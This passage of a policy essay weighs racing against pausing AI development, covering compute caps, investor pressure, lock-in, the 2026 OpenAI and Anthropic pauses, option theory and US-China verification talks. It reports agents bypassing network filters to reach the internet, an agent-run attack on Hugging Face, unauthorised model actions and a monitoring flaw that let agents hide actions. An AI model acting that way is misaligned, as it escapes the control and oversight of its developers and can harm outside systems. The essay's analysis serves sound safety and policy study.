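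Inspectors could also verify a laboratory's total research compute instead of the size of each run, beginning by counting its chips. Cunningham and colleagues cite an estimate that only 10 percent of OpenAI's research compute in 2024 went into final training runs, with the rest going into experiments. A cap on the total would cover both. This works for large laboratories trying to build the most capable models, which still take enormous amounts of compute, but much less well for older capabilities that come to require little compute, such as those of a model that was dangerous three years earlier.

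### Money and dependence

Companies more than doubled their investment in AI worldwide in 2025, according to Stanford HAI. Generative AI, which produces text, images or code, reached nearly 53 percent of the population within three years, faster than the personal computer or the internet. Stanford HAI estimates that it gives American consumers $172 billion a year in value beyond what they pay. A government that suddenly shut these services down would anger many users, though users could keep the models they already have if research only slowed.

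Investors limit AI companies more directly than customers do. The companies' revenue has grown about threefold a year, but Cunningham and colleagues note that outside investment still pays for most of what the companies spend. A company that slows down could therefore lose its funding while its sales are still rising. According to Fortune, Anthropic was worth almost $1 trillion in June and was preparing to sell shares to the public while urging an industrywide pause. People who buy those shares will pay a price based on fast growth. It is too early to know whether they would stop the company from slowing down, but a company of that size would find it very difficult to buy them out.

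Building a data centre creates an owner, and often lenders, who will oppose any rule that makes it less profitable. The money already spent is not in itself a reason to race, because the owner can't recover it whether or not they race, and can use the chips to serve customers.

These interests sometimes lose. Cunningham and colleagues point out that local opposition in the United States stopped at least 20 data-centre projects in the first three months of 2026, and that developers have cancelled $85 billion worth of projects in three years. Most other businesses don't depend on AI much yet. In a survey they cite of over 5,000 executives, nine in ten said AI had not affected their firm's productivity or employment over the previous three years. So the laboratories and their backers already have strong financial reasons to keep racing, but the wider economy could still forgo faster AI with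 little loss. That may change, since the same executives expected AI to raise productivity by 1.4 percent over the next three years.

### Lock-in of power or values

Lock-in is a situation that people can no longer change from within, such as a permanent dictatorship. Finnveden, Riedel and Shulman (2022), in *AGI and lock-in*, argue that AGI would make extreme kinds of lock-in technically possible. Past regimes changed partly because their rulers died and later generations disagreed about what the founders wanted. Computers can preserve a record of goals exactly by comparing copies and repairing errors, and AI systems that pursue those goals don't age. *AGI and lock-in* concludes that institutions built from such systems could competently pursue almost any goals for millions of years, and plausibly trillions.

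The argument assumes that someone will build AGI and align it with the intended goals, which researchers don't yet know how to do. It also assumes that the resulting institution will be strong enough to defeat every rival and every rebellion. *What is lock-in* quotes a definition by Riedel that states this condition explicitly. Under that definition, values are locked in when an AGI is the world's single highest decision-maker and its values don't change. Showing that such a world is possible doesn't show that it is likely, or that racing is the most likely way to reach it.

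Racing could concentrate power if one side pulled far ahead. Cunningham and colleagues think that in a self-sustaining acceleration, a small technical advantage could become a large difference in power, and that political elites might use a temporary increase in their power to capture institutions. A close race would instead spread power among several states or companies, each able to block the others. Restraint carries some of the same risk, because enforcing a permanent worldwide ban would require an authority with great power over everyone else.

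Lock-in would be the least reversible effect of racing, but the concern rests entirely on forecasts. Nothing observed so far comes close to it. Companies have repeatedly overtaken one another, and the American lead over China is a matter of months. Someone who thinks lock-in has a 1 percent chance could still reasonably give it a lot of weight, provided they also count the chance that restraint would cause it.

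### Whether slow adoption leaves time

Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor, computer scientists at Princeton University, made the best-known case against this kind of alarm in a 2025 essay. *AI as Normal Technology*, Narayanan's slides based on that essay, separates the invention of new methods, such as large language models, from the products companies build with them and from the slow process by which people adopt and adapt to those products. Laboratories race mainly over methods. Narayanan stresses the large gap between models and products, and says that testing a model doesn't reveal whether a product built on it is useful.

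If hospitals, courts and factories take decades to reorganise around AI, people will have time to notice and correct mistakes, and a faster race between laboratories would do much less lasting damage than advocates of restraint fear. *AI is Not Normal Technology*, a reply to Narayanan and Kapoor, summarises their advice that governments should reduce uncertainty and make society resilient. In their view, drastic measures based on the difficulty of controlling superintelligence would make matters worse if AI turned out to be an ordinary technology.

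The evidence that people adopted chatbots quickly is mostly compatible with the evidence that firms have seen little effect from AI. More than half the population can try a chatbot within three years because trying one takes a few minutes. A firm has to change its jobs and procedures before AI makes it much more productive, which helps explain why nine in ten executives had seen no effect. Narayanan and Kapoor appear to be right about most of the economy so far.

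In the LessWrong reply, the author accepts much of this and thinks Narayanan and Kapoor are probably closer to right than wrong about how much the labour market will have changed by 2035. But the author argues that a technology whose effects arrive gradually at first may still turn out to be unlike any before it. That is a fair logical point, though it isn't evidence that the effects will speed up. The author also concludes that because AI is not a normal technology, the West must not slow its defences while its adversaries speed up their attacks, which advocates of restraint would dislike. Rejecting Narayanan and Kapoor's view therefore doesn't settle the choice between racing and restraint.

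A better reason to doubt that slow adoption leaves enough time is that AI laboratories can adopt their own tools without waiting for anyone else, which is why Claude's role in Anthropic's research grew so quickly. Cunningham and colleagues describe how AI could accelerate in a narrow set of skills, such as programming and improving algorithms, while the rest of the economy barely changed. An AI system that learned to evade its monitors would be dangerous even if no one outside the laboratory used it yet.

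Even a narrow acceleration could stall. If two necessary steps each account for half the cost of training a model, and AI makes one almost free, the total cost only halves, and further progress depends on the step that AI can't improve. Cunningham and colleagues expect such "growth spurts", and human code review at Anthropic is an early example of a bottleneck that could end one.

Slow adoption therefore helps much more with some effects of racing than with others. It gives governments years to prevent most businesses from becoming dependent on ever faster AI, and it may limit how quickly anyone could turn a technical lead into lasting power. It does little to preserve readable reasoning. The laboratories could lose that in one or two generations of models, though they can still choose to keep it. Slow adoption also can't make a training method secret again once researchers around the world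 know it.

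## Pauses tried in 2026 and plans for keeping options open

A laboratory that can stop in time has some protection against the lasting harms of racing. In the second half of 2026, OpenAI and Anthropic stopped part of their work after their models took unauthorised actions. OpenAI also shelved a model it had planned to release.

| Episode | Trigger | What stopped | For how long |
|---|---|---|---|
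| OpenAI, summer | The attack on Hugging Face, and signs that its next model was a very capable hacker | Some training of models meant for release | Two weeks, longer for the largest run |
| Anthropic, summer | Two incidents reported in late July | Some training of unreleased models | Several weeks |
| OpenAI, September | An agent reached the live internet during training | Training, testing and tool use for its most capable models | 11 days |
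| OpenAI, GPT-6.1 Astra | Poor results in internal safety tests | A public release planned for October | No new date when the news broke |

### What stopped and what continued

OpenAI's summer pause consisted of several overlapping pauses. According to OpenAI's *Pacing model development in an era of cyber-critical capabilities* (2026), the company first stopped running frontier models in its research clusters wherever they could execute code or use tools to reach the internet. It soon restored a limited way to run code, then checked each kind of work before letting it resume. It also stopped reinforcement learning for two weeks on the models it was preparing for release. Fortune (2026) reported that smaller training runs, other research and product work continued. On 7 August OpenAI added that its next model, Astra, might be able to break into well-protected systems without human guidance.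 Axios' *OpenAI's Astra model delay spotlights AI scaling risks* (2026) described the delay to Astra as possibly the first public case of a frontier laboratory slowing a model because of its hacking ability.

OpenAI worked out its conditions for resuming during the pause and decided for itself when it had met them. Risky work had to run in stronger isolation. For models at least as capable as GPT-5.6 Sol, automated monitors had to watch all reinforcement learning and all testing that involved tools. If a monitor reports a likely breach of a critical security boundary, staff are expected to pause the activity unless they can establish within 30 minutes that it is a false alarm. OpenAI's *Path to Astra* (2026) reports that the largest run restarted on 28 August, after the new requirements were in place, and that OpenAI was still holding back some smaller experiments.

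Nolan (2026), in *Anthropic pauses some AI training following rogue agent hacks*, reports that Anthropic was the second of the leading laboratories to reveal such a pause. Two incidents led to it, and in one of them Claude Mythos 5 took unauthorised actions. Anthropic's 31 August post, *Improving our alignment and security efforts*, describes a partial halt in which the company stopped external cyber evaluations and paused its higher-risk training environments for several weeks.

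The September incident began with an ordinary search task in which an agent in training had to identify a person from biographical details and clues in a blog post, using only a stored copy of the web. When its search tool returned irrelevant results, it tried to query other search engines directly and failed. It then found a gap in the network filter and reached a public chatbot. *OpenAI takes big step after agent bypasses internet restrictions* (2026) reports that before resuming, OpenAI had to confirm that it had closed the gap and complete further attempts to break its own defences.

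During this pause, OpenAI told teams of AI agents to try to escape from their restricted environments. The agents found previously unknown software flaws and badly configured services that let them move between systems and reach the internet. OpenAI made repairs and resumed training on 1 October, according to The Tribune's *OpenAI resumes frontier AI model training after 11-day pause over security concerns*. OpenAI had already said it would not resume training the model that caused the incident.

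The September pause is good evidence that developers can learn from a short stop, since OpenAI found these flaws by studying models it already had. But it started looking because a model had done something unexpected in training, so what it learned depended on development as well as on pausing.

OpenAI did not announce the restart until 23 October, according to The Straits Times' *OpenAI resumes frontier AI training after security overhaul* (2026). A rival relying on public statements would have thought for three weeks that OpenAI was still paused. Such delays make it harder for rivals to stop together.

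The case of GPT-6.1 Astra differed because OpenAI held back a product. The Wall Street Journal reported on 28 September that OpenAI had shelved the release after the model did not reliably stay within its authorised limits in internal tests. Four weeks earlier, *Path to Astra* had called its predecessor, Astra, OpenAI's most aligned model to date. In tests designed to tempt models into attacking surrounding systems, Sol had tried to attack 56 percent of the time and Astra never had. Although the tests that GPT-6.1 failed may have been harder, Astra's good results were a poor guide to its successor's behaviour.

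### Too short to measure a loss

OpenAI says the new security work "incurred great cost and delays to frontier research", but outsiders could see little of either. Astra came out on 3 September, and Axios' *"Welcome to the AGI era," OpenAI says as GPT-6 Astra debuts* (2026) reports that OpenAI built it with its largest training run so far, on more than 100,000 chips. Fortune (2026) reports that the number of experiments per researcher had reached a record in mid-August. That figure counts experiments of any size equally, so it could rise while the largest run was on hold.

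Rankings are no more helpful. The programmer Simon Willison noted at Astra's launch that Artificial Analysis gave it 61 points, the same as Sol and five fewer than Anthropic's Claude Fable 5.1. By 7 September, four days later, Artificial Analysis had changed its method, which closed the gap and put Astra and Fable 5.1 in joint first place with 53 points each. A two-week delay would probably have lowered Astra's relative position by much less than five points. In 2024 and 2025, two weeks of progress added about 0.65 points on average to Epoch AI's index, too little for Epoch to count as a difference when it measures China's lag.

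The safeguards might eventually delay OpenAI more than the pause did. OpenAI estimates that monitoring adds roughly 20 percent to the compute needed for the work it monitors. If that applied to all research, a fixed compute budget would support only 83 percent as much of it. Under the square-root rule from the slowdown projections, research would run at about 91 percent of its former speed, a loss of about one month a year. The actual loss is probably smaller, since OpenAI doesn't monitor everything in this way.

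These pauses are weak evidence about what would happen in a year-long national pause. Researchers are unlikely to leave a company because one kind of training stops for two weeks, and investors and customers hardly have time to react. OpenAI and Anthropic also held back work at about the same time, so neither left its closest competitor free to pull ahead. A Chinese developer six months behind still had plenty of published American models to learn from, so nobody could observe how China would respond to a real American slowdown.

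The companies also had a much easier question to answer than the one a long pause would address. OpenAI stopped in September to repair a known fault, and its engineers could check whether the repair had worked. Advocates of a long pause want time to find out whether far more capable models can be made safe, and no comparable check exists for that. Still, the 2026 pauses show that a laboratory can stop some of its most important work and restart within weeks, which supports the view that a short pause is easy to reverse.

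### Anthropic's weaker pledge

In February 2026, Anthropic revised its Responsible Scaling Policy and dropped its promise to pause development if it lacked adequate safeguards. Semafor's *Anthropic eases AI safety restrictions to avoid slowing development* (2026) reports that under the new version, the company would no longer pause if it lacked a significant lead over a competitor. The newsletter Transformer headlined its article about the change "The end of voluntary pauses".

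The headline was wrong within six months, because Anthropic and OpenAI both paused voluntarily that summer. But neither company paused because it had concluded that its next generation of models could not be made safe, which is the situation the old pledge was meant to cover.

The argument for the new condition is reasonable. If a company without a lead stops, its rivals keep pushing the frontier and the world faces nearly the same danger. A company with a lead can stop without letting anyone pass it. But in a close race, every company can use the lack of a clear lead as an excuse to continue. In September Anthropic was ahead of OpenAI on one version of Artificial Analysis' index and level on the next, so it could have cited one version to claim a lead or the other to deny it.

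OpenAI left a similar gap in its September commitment. It promised to respond to unacceptable risks, "including by slowing or stopping" work on systems it could not sufficiently safeguard, but gave no test for when a risk becomes unacceptable.

### What makes an option usable

Ron Adner and Daniel Levinthal, who study business strategy, warned in *What Is Not a Real Option* (2004) that companies often describe exploratory projects as options when the projects lack the features that make an option valuable. The holder of an option to buy a share has a right that the seller must honour, can lose no more than the option's price, and must use the option by a fixed date or let it lapse. A company exploring a new technology seldom faces such a date. When early results disappoint, its managers can change the design or look for other customers, and they keep funding the project because nobody can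 prove that every version will fail.

A laboratory that wants to keep the option of stopping has the same problem. Nobody can prove that the next model will be dangerous, so there is always a reason to train it and decide afterwards. The laboratory can use the option only if somebody has the authority to stop the work, the burden of keeping that authority is limited, and a particular event forces a decision. OpenAI's September pause met these conditions reasonably well because the company controlled its own training, the repairs took days, and the breach forced a decision. Its general promise to stop when risks are unacceptable is not tied to any such event.

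### Preparing to regulate without regulating

Winter and Bullock (2026), in *Radical Optionality*, want governments to build the ability to regulate AI while mostly holding off from restricting it. They assume that transformative AI, with effects at least as large as those of the industrial revolution, could arrive within ten years, and that nobody yet knows what it will be able to do. They also think a technology this important to the military will eventually need some government oversight, and that officials will take years to learn how to provide it. In their view, governments that begin only when the danger is obvious will be too late to respond sensibly.

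Winter and Bullock's programme is mostly about information and staff. Companies would report safety results to the government, outside auditors would check their claims, and employees who disclosed serious dangers would have legal protection. Governments would hire experts, test models themselves and help laboratories protect their model weights from theft. Winter and Bullock think the burden on companies would be very small. They estimate that a reporting rule the Biden administration proposed, which the government later abandoned, would have required about five companies to send one email each every few months.

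They also want rules that officials can update. California's SB 1047, which the governor vetoed in 2024, would have covered only models that cost more than $100 million to train. Months later, DeepSeek apparently spent less than $6 million, excluding earlier research, on the final training run of the model on which it built R1. A threshold based on training cost would have missed one of the most important models of the year. An agency could have revised the definition much faster than the legislature.

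"Radical" refers to the budget. Winter and Bullock say that governments should spend almost unlimited money on such measures, because even a 5 percent chance of some benefit would justify the cost many times over. This doesn't follow without an estimate of how large the benefit would be. Suppose a programme costs $1 billion and has a 5 percent chance of working, and that a disaster would cost $100 trillion. If success would lower the chance of disaster by 0.1 percentage points, the programme is worth $5 billion. If success would lower it by only 0.01 points, the programme is worth $500 million, which is less than it costs, and the government should spend the money on something better.

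Judged by Adner and Levinthal's argument, *Radical Optionality* does best on cost but does less to give anyone the authority to act. Winter and Bullock leave out broader emergency powers because they fear that a government could use them to punish opponents or entrench itself. They point to the US government's dispute with Anthropic, in which it appeared to be using powers meant for foreign adversaries against a domestic company. That is a serious reason for caution, but without broader powers, a well-informed agency might still have to ask Congress for permission to stop a training run.

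The missing event could come from what Winter and Bullock call if-then commitments, rules that take effect only when a stated condition is met. They recommend such rules but don't propose a specific condition. Without one, officials could collect excellent information for years without ever having to use it.

### The same theory as a case for waiting

In *The Value of Waiting*, Rinehart (2025) uses option theory to argue against passing AI laws too soon. He works at the American Enterprise Institute, a think tank that generally favours free markets. In his view, regulators can act now or later, and waiting lets them see where problems arise before they write rules. He doesn't think waiting would leave AI ungoverned, since he counts more than 500 federal regulations, standards and other documents relevant to AI, in addition to consumer protection law, product recalls and the courts.

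Winter and Bullock agree with much of this, including that regulations are hard to change and that governments are bad at predicting technology. Advocates of restraint disagree with Rinehart about which act is irreversible. Rinehart worries about a bad law that stays on the books, while they worry about harm that no later law can repair.

An invented example shows how much depends on this. A legislature can pass a safety law now or wait a year, by which time it will know whether the law was needed. An unnecessary law costs 10 if the legislature repeals it after a year, and 100 if it lasts for ten. If the law was needed, waiting costs 20 when society can repair the harm and 200 when it can't. With *p* as the chance that the law is needed, passing it now is better when

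*p* × cost of waiting > (1 − *p*) × cost of an unnecessary law

The table shows how high *p* has to be.

| | Unnecessary law lasts one year | Unnecessary law lasts ten years |
|---|---|---|
| Society can repair the harm | 33% | 83% |
| The harm is permanent | 5% | 33% |

Someone who thinks that laws last and harms don't should wait unless the law is very likely to be needed, while someone who thinks that harms last and laws don't should act on a 5 percent chance that it is needed. If both last, the answer is the same as if neither does, because both potential losses are ten times as large.

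Rinehart advises that for the gravest dangers, detection matters more than prevention. That works if a response is still possible after detection. According to OpenAI's technical report on the Hugging Face attack, the company found on 20 July that its own agents had probably carried out an attack that had ended a week earlier. The damage was small and everyone could respond. A system that had spread to thousands of other people's computers during that week would have been much harder to deal with.

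Waiting can become hard to undo if a legislature makes it compulsory. In June 2025 a bill in Congress would have stopped states from enforcing most AI laws for ten years, but the Senate removed that part by 99 votes to 1. Winter and Bullock object that Congress seldom passes laws (only 27 bills became law in 2023). It would therefore have been unlikely to lift the ban or replace the state laws with federal ones. Option theory supports a state legislature that chooses to wait while free to change its mind the next year, and the bill would have removed that freedom for ten years.

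### Inspectors, chips and a hotline

A government or laboratory that wants to stop together with its rivals needs to know what those rivals are doing. Amodei's plan starts with outside evaluators inside each company, and a pilot at OpenAI suggests that they can find problems the company has missed. The Straits Times reports that METR and Redwood Research, another AI safety organisation, found several weaknesses in OpenAI's internal systems. One could have let agents hide hundreds of their actions from monitoring. OpenAI said it had since fixed all the weaknesses affecting its production safeguards, but METR and Redwood had not verified the repairs. Outside evaluators can supply information and create public pressure, but they can't order a company to stop.

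Checking between countries would probably have to involve the chips. Yonadav Shavit's *What Does It Take to Catch a Chinchilla?* (2023) proposes that chips occasionally save a record of the model they are training. The developer would log the whole training run, and inspectors could test whether the saved records matched the log. In *Verifying International Agreements on AI* (2025), Mauricio Baker and colleagues describe six largely independent approaches, including security features built into chips, separate monitoring devices attached to them and whistleblower programmes. They warn that engineers have yet to build or thoroughly test many of the necessary technologies.

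Funding this research now is close to a textbook option, since it costs little, slows nobody down and makes an agreement possible later. But much of its value depends on acting before the agreement exists. If the world's stock of AI chips keeps growing 2.5-fold a year, and every new chip has monitoring features starting today, those chips will provide 84 percent of AI computing power in two years. The remaining 16 percent will be today's stock of around 20 million H100-equivalents. A large training run needs about 32,000, so inspectors would still have to track the old chips by other means.

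The United States and China have begun with a much simpler step. At their summit in late September 2026, they agreed to hold talks and set up a channel for reporting AI incidents. *U.S. and China agree to "super intelligence" dialogue amid AI tensions* (Berkowitz, 2026) reports that the two sides were due to meet for the talks by November. According to InfoCom's *ΗΠΑ και Κίνα συμφώνησαν σε κανάλι επικοινωνίας για περιστατικά ΤΝ* (2026), the White House announcement did not specify when the channel would start, which incidents it would cover, or what each side would tell the other.

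By 11 November, US Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent was saying that the dialogue had been established but the channel was still being set up. *US, China Launch New AI Dialogue* (2026), from the Russian state news agency Sputnik, also quotes him as saying he expects the two countries to exchange methods for testing advanced models before release.

In VOA's *US, China plan AI incident channel*, the consultant Paul Triolo says each government would still have to require its own companies to report serious incidents, and the two would then have to agree on how serious an incident must be before one tells the other. He thinks a likely trigger is an AI agent breaking into websites or other systems in either country. Kyle Chan expects a higher threshold, such as an accidental attack that shuts down a hospital. The Hugging Face attack would clearly meet Triolo's threshold but might not meet Chan's.

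The channel therefore depends on companies reporting incidents, one of the measures in *Radical Optionality*, because a president can't warn Beijing about an incident that an American company has kept to itself. Even with good reporting, the channel gives neither country a right to inspect the other or to demand a halt. It might help a future pause most by giving officials practical experience, since those who had already exchanged warnings could use the same channel to announce when a pause began and when it would end. Chris McGuire thinks the summit's limited results may be close to the most that relations between the two countries allow.

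### Pauses that do not end

Matthew Barnett, who objected earlier that appeals to option value prove too much, also argues in *The Possibility of an Indefinite AI Pause* (2023) that a call for a pause in general could plausibly lead to one with no end, which would be far worse than a brief one. If he is right, a policy meant to preserve options could remove the option of having advanced AI at all.

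Governments have kept restrictions long after the original reasons for them weakened. The United States banned civil supersonic flights over land in 1973 because of the noise. Engineers later found ways to make supersonic aircraft quieter, but the ban was still in force when President Trump ordered its repeal in 2025. In October 2014 the US government stopped funding certain experiments that could make influenza, SARS and MERS viruses more dangerous. Unlike the supersonic ban, this pause came with a task to complete, which was to create a procedure for reviewing such experiments. The government lifted the pause in December 2017, once it had that procedure.

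The simplest reply to Barnett is to give the law an expiry date. In the invented example, a law that ends after a year unless the legislature renews it belongs in the left-hand column. If the harm would be permanent, the expiry date lowers the chance of danger needed to justify the law from 33 to 5 percent. Advocates of restraint therefore have their own reason to want expiry dates, because they need much less evidence to justify a law that ends by itself.

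The value of an expiry date depends on how well legislators decide whether to renew the law. Temporary laws can become permanent. In 1998 Congress barred new state and local taxes on internet access for three years, then extended the ban several times and made it permanent in 2016. Conversely, Congress passes so few laws that it might let an AI restriction lapse through inaction when the danger was as great as ever. Companies that knew the expiry date could also stockpile chips and wait.

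Criteria for resuming avoid that problem because they depend on what people have learned, but some are much easier to apply than others. In October 2025 the Future of Life Institute published a statement calling for a ban on developing superintelligence until there is strong public support and broad scientific consensus that it can be done safely. The statement does not define how broad the consensus must be or who would measure it, so opponents could always say that the condition had not been met. Engineers could check OpenAI's September conditions within days, but those conditions covered only the faults that OpenAI knew how to look for.

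Amodei's proposed law combines a date with a judgement, since an agency could extend its waiting period of 60 to 90 days. Of the plans considered here, it comes closest to Adner and Levinthal's idea of a real option, because the law would provide the authority, the initial commitment would be limited, and the end of the waiting period would force a decision. It would lose much of that resemblance if the agency could extend the wait indefinitely. Officials would have a reason to keep extending it, because the public would blame them much more readily for a disaster they had allowed than for a cure they had delayed. The law could weaken that incentive by making each extension expire on a fixed date and requiring the agency to state publicly which test result would end it.
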